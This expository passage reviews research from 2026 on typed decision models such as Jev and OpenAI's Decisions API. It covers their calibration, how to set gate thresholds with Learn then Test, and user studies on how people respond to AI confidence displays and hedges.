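A request contains a "state," which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions with their allowed answers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example from an emergency department. The state is a note about a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pressure and very low blood pressure, and the question is how urgently he needs care. A small open model returned probabilities of 0.896 for "immediate," 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent."

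Version 1.13 of Jev accepts three types of question, which Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, describe:

- **Choice:** The caller lists up to 255 options, and Jev returns the likeliest one and a probability for each.
- **Score:** The caller describes 2 to 10 ordered levels. Jev returns a probability for each level and their weighted average.
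- **Noul:** The caller asks a yes-or-no question, and Jev returns the probability of "yes."

Version 1.14 added a fourth type, Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*.

A score that averages levels weighted by their probabilities can hide a split between high and low levels. If damage to a parcel has a probability of 0.5 of being level 0 (none), 0.1 of being level 1 (slight) and 0.4 of being level 2 (severe), the score is 0.9, which looks like slight damage even though that is the least likely level.

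Many of these models also return a field named "confidence," which is easy to misread. In the emergency example it was 0.632, although the chosen option had a probability of 0.896. Delaunay found that the field measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not how often the model is right. Four of the five models in that study subtract the entropy, as a share of its maximum, from 1. Jev's formula is

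$$\frac{K p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1},$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ the highest probability. It would give 0.844 for the same patient, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 on this field would accept the decision with one formula and reject it with the other. With Jev's formula, a value of 0.8 also corresponds to a top probability of 0.90 when there are two options but only 0.82 when there are ten. It is safer to set the threshold on the top probability itself.

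### What the vendors claim

According to AI Engineer, TypeSafe trains Jev for calibration with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges \$0.042 per million input tokens. Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models* that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward, or any results on public benchmarks.

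OpenAI announced a similar product, the Decisions API, on September 29 and opened it to all customers on October 22. OpenAI's guide, *Decisions*, lists three uses: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options, and scoring text and images against a rubric. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a "predicate" gives the probability that a condition is true, a "choice" selects one of the developer's options, and a "score" rates the input against ordered levels. Simon Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) shows the API returning a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals.

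In *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), OpenAI claims that the API is up to ten times faster than using the same model, GPT-6 Luna, through its ordinary API. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI reconfigured Luna instead of building a specially calibrated model. Developers therefore have no particular reason to expect the API's probabilities to be calibrated until they have tested them.

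### How this differs from reading a language model's probabilities

A typed decision model's probabilities for a list of options always add up to 1, while an ordinary language model's can add up to less (see the second section). Laya, an open model that Brom tested alongside Jev, puts a marker before each option in its input. A small network turns the model's activations at each marker into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The same network scores every option, so the caller can change the number and meaning of the options with each request. Laya's multilingual version reads at most 1,024 tokens and cuts off the rest of the state without warning.

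A language model can do nearly the same job. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) label the options A, B, C and so on, run the model once, and apply the softmax to the logits of those letters alone. When Deußer and colleagues did this with two open models, the median share of probability on valid answers was 0.997 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-E4B. Rescaling therefore mattered far less than it did for the older, smaller models in the third section.

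Geuter and colleagues tested Jev and several open models on 2,352 questions of their own. They scored each model by averaging its calibration and its accuracy, corrected for guessing, with a maximum score of 100. Without extra training, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 and Jev scored 80.1. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma scored 89.0.

The first result is more convincing because the fine-tuned model had two advantages on this test. Some of its training questions came from the same code that generated part of the test, although with different random seeds. It was also trained partly on answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the three models that checked most of the test's labels.

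Tang and Zheng reached a similar conclusion about the format from 28 papers posted within nine days of Jev's release. None showed that a special output layer is more accurate than reading the option probabilities from a comparable language model. In one study that matched the underlying model, data and training budget, the special layer did not improve average accuracy. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost.

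### Accuracy and calibration in independent tests

Deußer and colleagues ran the broadest evaluation of Jev, sending it 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than \$10. Jev got 95% to 99% right on film reviews, school science and choosing how a text continues. It scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on 27 datasets, but the two models' margins of error overlapped on 16 of them. Jev did much worse on African languages and on deciding whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows what Jev was trained on, so its training data may have included some of the test questions.

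Deußer and colleagues found the probabilities for choice questions well calibrated, but yes-or-no questions needed more carefully chosen thresholds. On a set of 116 messages, some of which tried to hijack a model with hidden instructions, a threshold of 0.5 flagged no harmless messages but missed half of the attacks. The probabilities ranked attacks above harmless messages very reliably, with an AUROC of 0.982, so the problem was mainly the threshold. In a test on unfair clauses in terms of service, choosing thresholds from 1,000 labeled examples raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

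Other researchers found Jev less well calibrated. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Brom, Jev's probabilities were systematically too low on synthetic cases and changed with the wording of the question. When some errors are much more serious than others, acting on those probabilities could be worse than taking Jev's top answer.

#### Do the probabilities fit together?

Even a calibrated model can return inconsistent probabilities. It might give "the claim is supported" a probability of 0.7 and "the claim is not supported" 0.6, although the two must add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) looked for such contradictions in 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it was correct and whether it was not.

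| System | Average distance of the two probabilities from a sum of 1 |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 |

Jev was the most consistent on average, though its error was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. In 32 of 480 pairs, both of its answers fell on the same side of 0.5, so software with that threshold would have accepted both a statement and its opposite, or rejected both. Jev's probabilities for single labels were also too high, adding up to 1.14 instead of 1 when Li and colleagues asked about each label separately. Its probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average between a yes-or-no question and a choice question. A developer who sets a threshold should therefore test it with the form of question the software will use.

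Asking several questions in one request can change the answers too. In Delaunay's tests, this reversed 12% to 22% of yes-or-no decisions by a 0.8-billion-parameter model, but at most 0.2% of those by a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### When none of the options is right

A typed decision model can give a wrong answer a high probability even when every option is wrong, because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the mushroom app offers only "chanterelle" and "jack-o'-lantern," and a user photographs a third orange species, one of the two names must still get a probability of at least 0.5. The developer can add "none of these," but that helps only if the model gives that option the highest probability when neither name is right.

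Demir tested this with American case law. In each of 5,314 items, a court opinion cites an earlier case, and the model must pick the holding (the ruling on a point of law) that the court cites it for. Demir added the option that none of the listed holdings was right, then made that the correct answer in 1,670 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

In those 1,670 items, Jev still picked a holding 30.1% of the time and OpenAI's decision model 60.8%. The six language models that generated their answers, using little or no reasoning, did so between 37.8% and 85.6% of the time. So the type of model matters less than the particular model, and OpenAI's decision model did worse than the best generative model. Jev picked a holding least often, but it also wrongly chose "none" for 26.2% of the items whose correct holding was on the list, compared with less than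 8% for every generative model.

In practice, a wrong citation is worse than an unnecessary "none", since it may end up in a court filing, while the unnecessary "none" means one more search for a lawyer. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting the best generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed with it. The remaining items went to a person.

### Gates and the promises they make

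A gate is software that acts on its own when a probability is at or above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Vendors recommend gates, and customers have adopted them. For example, the file-storage company Box uses the Decisions API to sort business documents and sends those with lower confidence to reviewers, according to Newsroom America.

The previous section derived the threshold from the costs of errors, but a company may instead want to promise a level of accuracy, such as "95% of the decisions the gate makes alone will be correct." The obvious method is to grade a sample of the model's answers and choose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers are correct. Statisticians call the share observed in the sample a point estimate.

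A sample can overstate a gate's accuracy by chance. Suppose 96 of 100 accepted answers are correct. The point estimate is 96%, but a gate with a true accuracy of only 91% would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 91%, so the sample does not support a promise of 95% accuracy. If the true accuracy were 94%, just below the target, there would be a 44% chance that at least 95 of 100 accepted answers were correct.

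To promise 95% accuracy with the same certainty, a company needs at least 59 accepted answers without a single error, because

$$0.95^{59} = 0.048,$$

which is just below 5%, while $0.95^{58}$ is just above it. One error raises the number to 93, and four errors raise it to 181. Box evaluated the API on 30 insurance certificates. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 would give a lower bound of only 0.905.

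Choosing among many thresholds makes the problem worse, because each one tested is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If a company tested 20 bad thresholds on separate samples, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. If it tested them all on the same sample, the chance would be lower because the thresholds share many of the same answers, but it could still be well above 5%.

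### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a method called Learn then Test that prevents this. For a gate, one version works as follows:

1. Before looking at the graded sample, list the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. Starting with the strictest, calculate the lower bound on the accuracy of the answers it accepts.
3. If the bound is at least 95%, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first one that fails.
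4. Use the last threshold that passed. If none did, pass every case to a person.

Here is an invented sample:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Share correct | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| 0.95 | 160 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| 0.90 | 220 | 7 | 0.968 | 0.941 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 12 | 0.960 | 0.936 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 22 | 0.945 | 0.922 |

The point estimate sets the threshold at 0.80, and the gate decides 300 cases. Learn then Test stops at 0.90 and goes back to 0.95, so the gate decides 160. A person has to review the 140 cases the gate no longer decides, of which 130 were already right.

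The guarantee depends on the fixed order. The method can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. The guarantee no longer holds if someone looks at all the results and then chooses the best threshold.

The guarantee applies to the average accuracy of the accepted answers, so some of them can be less reliable than the average. If half of the accepted answers are always right and the other half are right 90% of the time, the overall accuracy is 95% and the gate meets a 95% guarantee. But if errors are so harmful that software should act only on answers with at least a 0.95 probability of being right, the second half should have gone to a person.

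### How often gates keep their promises

Brom's audit, dated October 28, 2026, tested these rules on Jev and five versions of Laya, mostly with short requests to a voice assistant. In each of 190 evaluations, Brom drew thousands of samples, used each rule to choose a threshold from them, and counted how often the gate then fell short of the promised accuracy. The gate fell short too often in 147 of the 190 evaluations with the point estimate, and in none with Learn then Test. With a third rule, which uses a Bayesian lower bound, the gate decided more cases on average than with Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but this rule lacks Learn then Test's guarantee.

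The point estimate failed even though these models separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. Brom labels the comparison exploratory, meaning that Brom either did not register it in advance or chose it after seeing data. The result is consistent with an earlier study that Brom cites, however, in which Messoudi and Mansar found that simple thresholds for yes-or-no decisions exceeded their error limit in about half of the settings.

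The graded sample and the later cases in the 190 evaluations also came from the same source, an advantage the rules may not have in real software. Brom then tried other sources. A gate calibrated on Jev's answers in English met its 95% guarantee in only 8 of 51 other locales (a locale is a language as people use it in a particular country). TypeSafe names English as Jev's main training language. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors, and a single typo could reverse a decision that had a probability of 0.9999. Brom wrote the analyses of locales and typing errors before running them, but still classes them as exploratory.

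Brom collected 2,989 and 3,003 items from outside the original data and called Jev again. The rules based on lower bounds met their guarantee in four of six cases, and even Learn then Test was among those that failed. Its guarantee holds only if the graded answers resemble later ones, and no calculation on the graded answers can establish that.

The direct remedy is to grade new answers whenever the source changes. For the 51 locales, that means at least 59 accepted answers in each, or 3,009 in total, even if Jev makes no errors. Changes over time also require new grading. When changes in the incoming cases made the model worse, choosing a new threshold in every period kept the promise most often. That result is exploratory too. Brom's one preregistered claim about such changes was that an automatic retraining loop would do better than its rivals, and it failed its test.

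## How people respond to a model's confidence

When software passes an uncertain case to a person, they have to decide how much to believe the model, as chatbot users do with every answer. Experiments on this measure three outcomes. Trust is how accurate or dependable people think the model is. Reliance is whether they follow its answer. Decision quality is how good their final choice is. If someone sees "95%" in the mushroom app and thinks better of the app, only their trust has changed. If they then eat the mushroom, they have relied on the app, and their decision was bad if the risk of poisoning was too high to justify the meal.

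### What people infer from an ordinary answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answer from its text alone. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, seeing the question and the model's explanation but not the probability the model assigned to the answer. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence from token probabilities, using the P(True) method for trivia.

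In the first experiment, 122 participants read ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 others read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure." The researchers varied this wording independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, to simulate a model that hedges correctly.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Participants, ordinary explanations | Participants, matched wording |
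|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Participants given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Participants also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

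The overestimates are harder to interpret than the poor discrimination. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the trivia unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the full pool of 5,000 questions correctly, but only 63% of those participants saw. A participant who expected 85%, the correct figure for the full pool, would therefore have looked overconfident. Expecting too high an overall accuracy can't explain an AUROC near 0.6, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

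The prompt may have made the explanations more persuasive than usual, because it included the model's answer and an instruction to explain it, but nothing to encourage the model to mention doubts.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed a good part of the gap. The table somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the same judgments to choose the probability cutoffs between "not sure," "somewhat sure" and "sure." Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, ECE was 0.203 and AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people and more varied hedges, gave similar results.

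#### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied the length of explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC across the three models was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version without an explanation. Both scores are low because the hedges in this comparison were unrelated to the model's confidence. A developer who asks for longer explanations may therefore raise users' trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

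#### Better judgments without better decisions

On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. They got 51% right in the GPT-3.5 experiments, where the model got 52%, and 45% right in the PaLM 2 experiments, where the model got 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

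Matched wording didn't improve these choices, even though it helped participants recognize doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' own lack of knowledge. Suppose the model's answer to a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right and the other three options have a 20% chance each. A participant who learns that the answer is doubtful should still choose it, unless they know something that favors another option. The warning would be more useful if participants could abstain or look the answer up, but the experiment allowed neither.

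People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.289 among participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right and 0.292 among the others.

#### First-person hedges

A hedge can improve people's decisions when they have other sources to check. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants answered medical questions with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its answers contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. They seemed to be more accurate because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects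 that were not statistically significant.

Trust and reliance both changed in this experiment, and decisions improved. The two kinds of hedge had different effects, so developers can't assume they are interchangeable, since phrases that express the same doubt may affect readers differently.

### Confidence inferred from speed and supposed competence

People also draw conclusions from cues outside the text. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with 506 participants in total. In the basic version, participants decided which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent either as another person or as a robot or computer algorithm,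 but the same procedure generated the choices and response times in both cases.

Participants consistently rated the artificial agent as more confident than the person, although the two behaved identically. The same happened with a general knowledge quiz, but the difference shrank when the agents judged emotions, a more subjective task. In the last experiment, changing what participants believed about the agents' abilities affected their ratings. People may therefore assume that computers are good at such tasks and infer that a computer must be sure of its answer.

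Participants also thought agents were more confident when they responded quickly or seemed to find the choice easy, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. Speed is a sensible sign of confidence in people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but it is less reliable for a chatbot, whose response time also depends on how busy the servers are and how much reasoning the developer has allowed.

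These experiments measured how confident an agent seemed, not whether participants believed it, and a participant could think an agent was very sure but wrong. The agents were also simple: they made a single choice and didn't write text as a chatbot does. Still, the results suggest that users would form an impression of how confident a chatbot is even if confident phrases were removed from its answers.

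### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can decline to answer, as a model can. In the preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, and everyone could decline to answer.

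The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong. The results therefore show what happens when people have access to bad advice, but they don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

In the first experiment, participants could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. The later experiments used its recorded answers instead. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing for declining. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

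| Experiment | "I don't know," no AI | "I don't know," with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
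| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The most striking drop, from 44% to 3%, comes from experiment 1b, which repeated the first experiment with recorded answers. The effect was also large in every other experiment, whether or not people had to ask for the advice.

Access to AI not only turned "I don't know" into wrong guesses but also lowered the share of correct answers, so some people who would have answered correctly by themselves must have given the model's wrong answer. People usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way from their own view toward the adviser's. But Capraro told IBM Think that these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether."

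#### What the payments changed

Participants rated their confidence in their answers only in experiment 2. Without payments, people working alone got 28% right and had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100. People with access to AI got 10% right but had an average confidence of 75.9, about 66 points above their accuracy. The comparison between confidence and accuracy is only approximate because participants rated their confidence on a general scale.

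Payments made people more careful. In experiment 2 they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in experiment 3 on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Those with access to AI also got more answers right. Payments had a modest effect on how often people declined to answer, and it was about the same size with and without AI. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence of that in any of the three experiments.

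We can use the table to estimate how much money the bad advice cost paid participants in experiment 3. Those working alone got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, so they lost about 3 cents over six questions. Those with access to AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, so they lost about 36 cents.

#### Whether following the advice was unreasonable

The drop in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too strong, since participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model fails on. A person who has often received correct answers from a chatbot may reasonably expect another one.

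With the payments in these experiments, answering was better than declining if the probability of being correct was above 0.5 (see the section on decisions). Paid participants with access to AI had an average confidence of 73.5 in experiment 2, so most of them were right to answer given their own estimates, but those estimates were wrong. Without payments, participants lost no more by answering wrongly than by declining.

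The experiments still show that people's doubts did little to protect them when the model was wrong. But the experiments don't show whether people using a model that is usually right would see the same drop in how often they answer "I don't know", or whether that drop would be bad, since answering more often could be an improvement with such a model.

### Confidence shown as a number or label

Showing the model's confidence might protect people from bad advice, but only if they know what the number means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't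 have to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

These interpretations would lead to different actions. Someone who thinks 85% of a text is accurate may expect a few minor slips in an otherwise sound answer, while someone who sees a 15% chance that the recommended drug dose is wrong has good reason to call a pharmacist.

In their survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind searching online. Of the respondents, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. The AUROC of about 0.6 in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that many of them overrated this ability.

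#### A large experiment with small effects

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right in some versions and wrong in others. Below the answer, participants saw a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with matching wording in the answer, or nothing. They rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales.

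Among people who saw some sign of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. An arbitrary label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were small, and people still rated wrong answers well above the middle of the scale.

The differences between formats were small too. Percentages produced the lowest trust, about 0.13 standard deviations below simple labels, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. These comparisons average trust across high and low confidence. If a format raised trust at 85% and lowered it by the same amount at 30%, its average would equal that of no indicator, even though people were responding to it as intended. Comparing trust at high and low confidence is therefore a better test of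 whether people used the indicators.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared, and trust was almost two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is expected, because a forecast of whether an answer is right adds little once the reader knows. The forecast may still have been useful beforehand, when a person would have had to decide.

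Wrong answers lowered trust in the chatbot more than correct answers raised it. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer proved wrong and rose by 0.45 when it proved right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more when the indicator had shown high confidence than when it had shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident error seems worse because the indicator led people to expect a correct answer. Part of the larger fall may also be because trust started higher.

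Nobody in the experiment had to choose a dose or decide whether to check one, so it measured neither reliance nor decision quality. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the indicators could not have helped anyone judge it. In real use, people would see many scores from the same product and could learn whether they meant anything.

#### Following a score over a whole exam

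Kapoor and colleagues, whose methods for measuring confidence were described earlier, tested this more directly in a preliminary study in which 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Each question came with the model's answer and a confidence score. The source of the score varied by group and included their fine-tuned classifier and, as a control, a random number generator.

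When people saw the classifier's scores, they agreed with the model more often if its confidence was high. When the scores were random, agreement was unrelated to the number displayed. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to confidence scores and use them when the scores are reliable.

The result has another possible explanation. A good score is high on questions the model gets right, and people who know the answer will agree with the model on those questions even if they never look at the score. Agreement would then rise with confidence for the classifier's scores but not for random ones, as it did in the study. To find out how much the score itself matters, researchers could show different people different scores for the same question and answer.

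Access to the scores helped the participants who did worst on the exam more than it helped participants on average. The worst performers had the least knowledge of their own to rely on, so this finding also gives some support to the view that people used the scores. But the study can't establish how large the benefit is, because each of the groups compared had only about 20 people.

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, warn that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if its answers are inaccurate. They argue that metacognitive sensitivity, the psychologists' term for discrimination, is crucial. A score that is high for every answer can only increase people's reliance on good and bad advice equally.

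### Why better confidence may not lead to better decisions

In an experiment that predates today's chatbots, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*) had people predict from census data, with an AI's help, whether someone's income was above a certain level. When people could see the AI's confidence, they followed it more at high confidence and less at low confidence, as intended, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

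Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 50 of them and gets 45 right, and a confidence of 0.6 in the other 50 and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and anyone who always follows it gets 75 right. Now suppose two people follow it only when its confidence is 0.9 and otherwise answer for themselves:

| Person's own accuracy on the uncertain questions | Right when following the model | Right when answering alone | Total |
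|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| 50% | 45 | 25 | 70 |

Two people saw the same calibrated scores and changed their reliance on the model in the same way, but one gained five correct answers and the other lost five. Low confidence is a reason to overrule the model only for someone who is more likely to be right than the model. Often no one involved is, because questions that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

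A person therefore needs a good estimate of their own accuracy as well as the model's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes how people decide whether to rely on a system by weighing their confidence in it against their confidence in themselves. A display can correct only their confidence in the system. If the second person in the table wrongly believes that they are right 70% of the time, they will overrule the model when they shouldn't, even with a calibrated score.

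#### When exaggerated confidence helps

Worse calibration can even improve decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, modeled how people use AI advice and used the model to adjust the AI's displayed confidence. Participants gave their own answer, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. On average across several tasks, people made better final judgments when the displayed confidence was higher than the AI's actual confidence.

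This makes sense if people discount advice. Suppose that someone's own estimate that an answer is right is $s$, the model displays a confidence of $m$, and the person moves a fraction $w$ of the way toward it. The final estimate is

$$s + w(m - s).$$

Suppose a person estimates a 0.40 probability that an answer is correct, the model's calibrated confidence is 0.64, and the best estimate is halfway between them, at 0.52. If the person moves only a third of the way toward the model's figure, they reach 0.48 and, with a threshold of 0.5, reject an answer they should have accepted. If the model displays 0.76 instead, the same person reaches 0.52 and accepts the answer, because the exaggerated confidence offsets the too-small weight they give it.

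The same adjustment is harmful if people give advice too much weight, as participants did in the film experiments. A person who fully adopts the model's number would already be at 0.64, and displaying 0.76 would move them further from 0.52. How people treat advice may depend on the task. The film questions concerned details that few people remember, and participants could read the AI's answer before giving their own. People who have to answer first, as in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, may hold on to their own view.

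The finding that calibrated wording improves people's judgment of a model is compatible with the finding that exaggerated scores can improve their decisions. Calibration describes the displayed score, but people may adjust that score in their heads before deciding. If they reliably adjust it in one direction, a developer can compensate by shifting the displayed score in the other.

A developer who inflates a model's displayed confidence because people discount advice needs a correction that suits everyone who sees the number. People discount advice by different amounts, and some may discount it more if they learn that the number is inflated. Others take the number literally, and some software compares it with a threshold. In both cases, an inflated number can lead to actions that shouldn't be taken.

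## Interfaces that present model output as a recommendation

The mushroom app computes probabilities for two species but shows only the name of the likelier one. Its developer has made the choice for the user and left out the other species, which is poisonous. The design implicitly assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, since only then is it always best to name the likelier species. This suits the user with the nature diary, but the cook needs a probability above 0.999 that the mushroom is edible. Nothing on the screen indicates that the two users need different levels of certainty.

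The developer could have used the same two probabilities to write other screens:

| Screen | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| "Chanterelle 95%, jack-o'-lantern (poisonous) 5%" | Apply their own costs, whether they want to cook the mushroom or record it |
| "Don't eat this. It is probably a chanterelle, but it could be a poisonous jack-o'-lantern." | Act safely without any arithmetic, and still write a name in the diary |
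| "Look under the cap. Chanterelles have blunt, forking ridges. Jack-o'-lanterns have thin, separate gills." | Gather evidence that the photograph may not show |

The percentages don't help a cook who thinks a 95% probability is safe enough. The warning depends on the developer's judgment of how bad poisoning is, and nearly everyone would share that judgment.

Suppose a beginner who looks under the cap reports seeing ridges on 95% of chanterelles and 5% of jack-o'-lanterns, and makes these mistakes independently of the app. Before the check, the odds of a chanterelle are 19 to 1. A report of ridges multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which gives 361 to 1, a probability of 0.997. That is still too low for the cook, who needs 1,000 to 1, but a second independent check of the same quality would be enough if it also indicated a chanterelle.

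### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence to check. Software can instead highlight the uncertain words, much as a spell-checker underlines misspelled ones. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that highlights based on token probability, the obvious measure of uncertainty, didn't help programmers.

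In one study, researchers gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution by OpenAI's model Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to fix the same solutions, then highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six had changed.

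| Measure | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked code they were likely to edit than when they marked improbable tokens. The speed advantage of edit highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant.

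A token can have a low probability because many others would work equally well. A new variable can have almost any name, so its name is often improbable without being wrong, as with "whirlpool bath" in the second section. In one task, the code added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based version highlighted only that "0," while the other version highlighted correct words such as "class" and "return."

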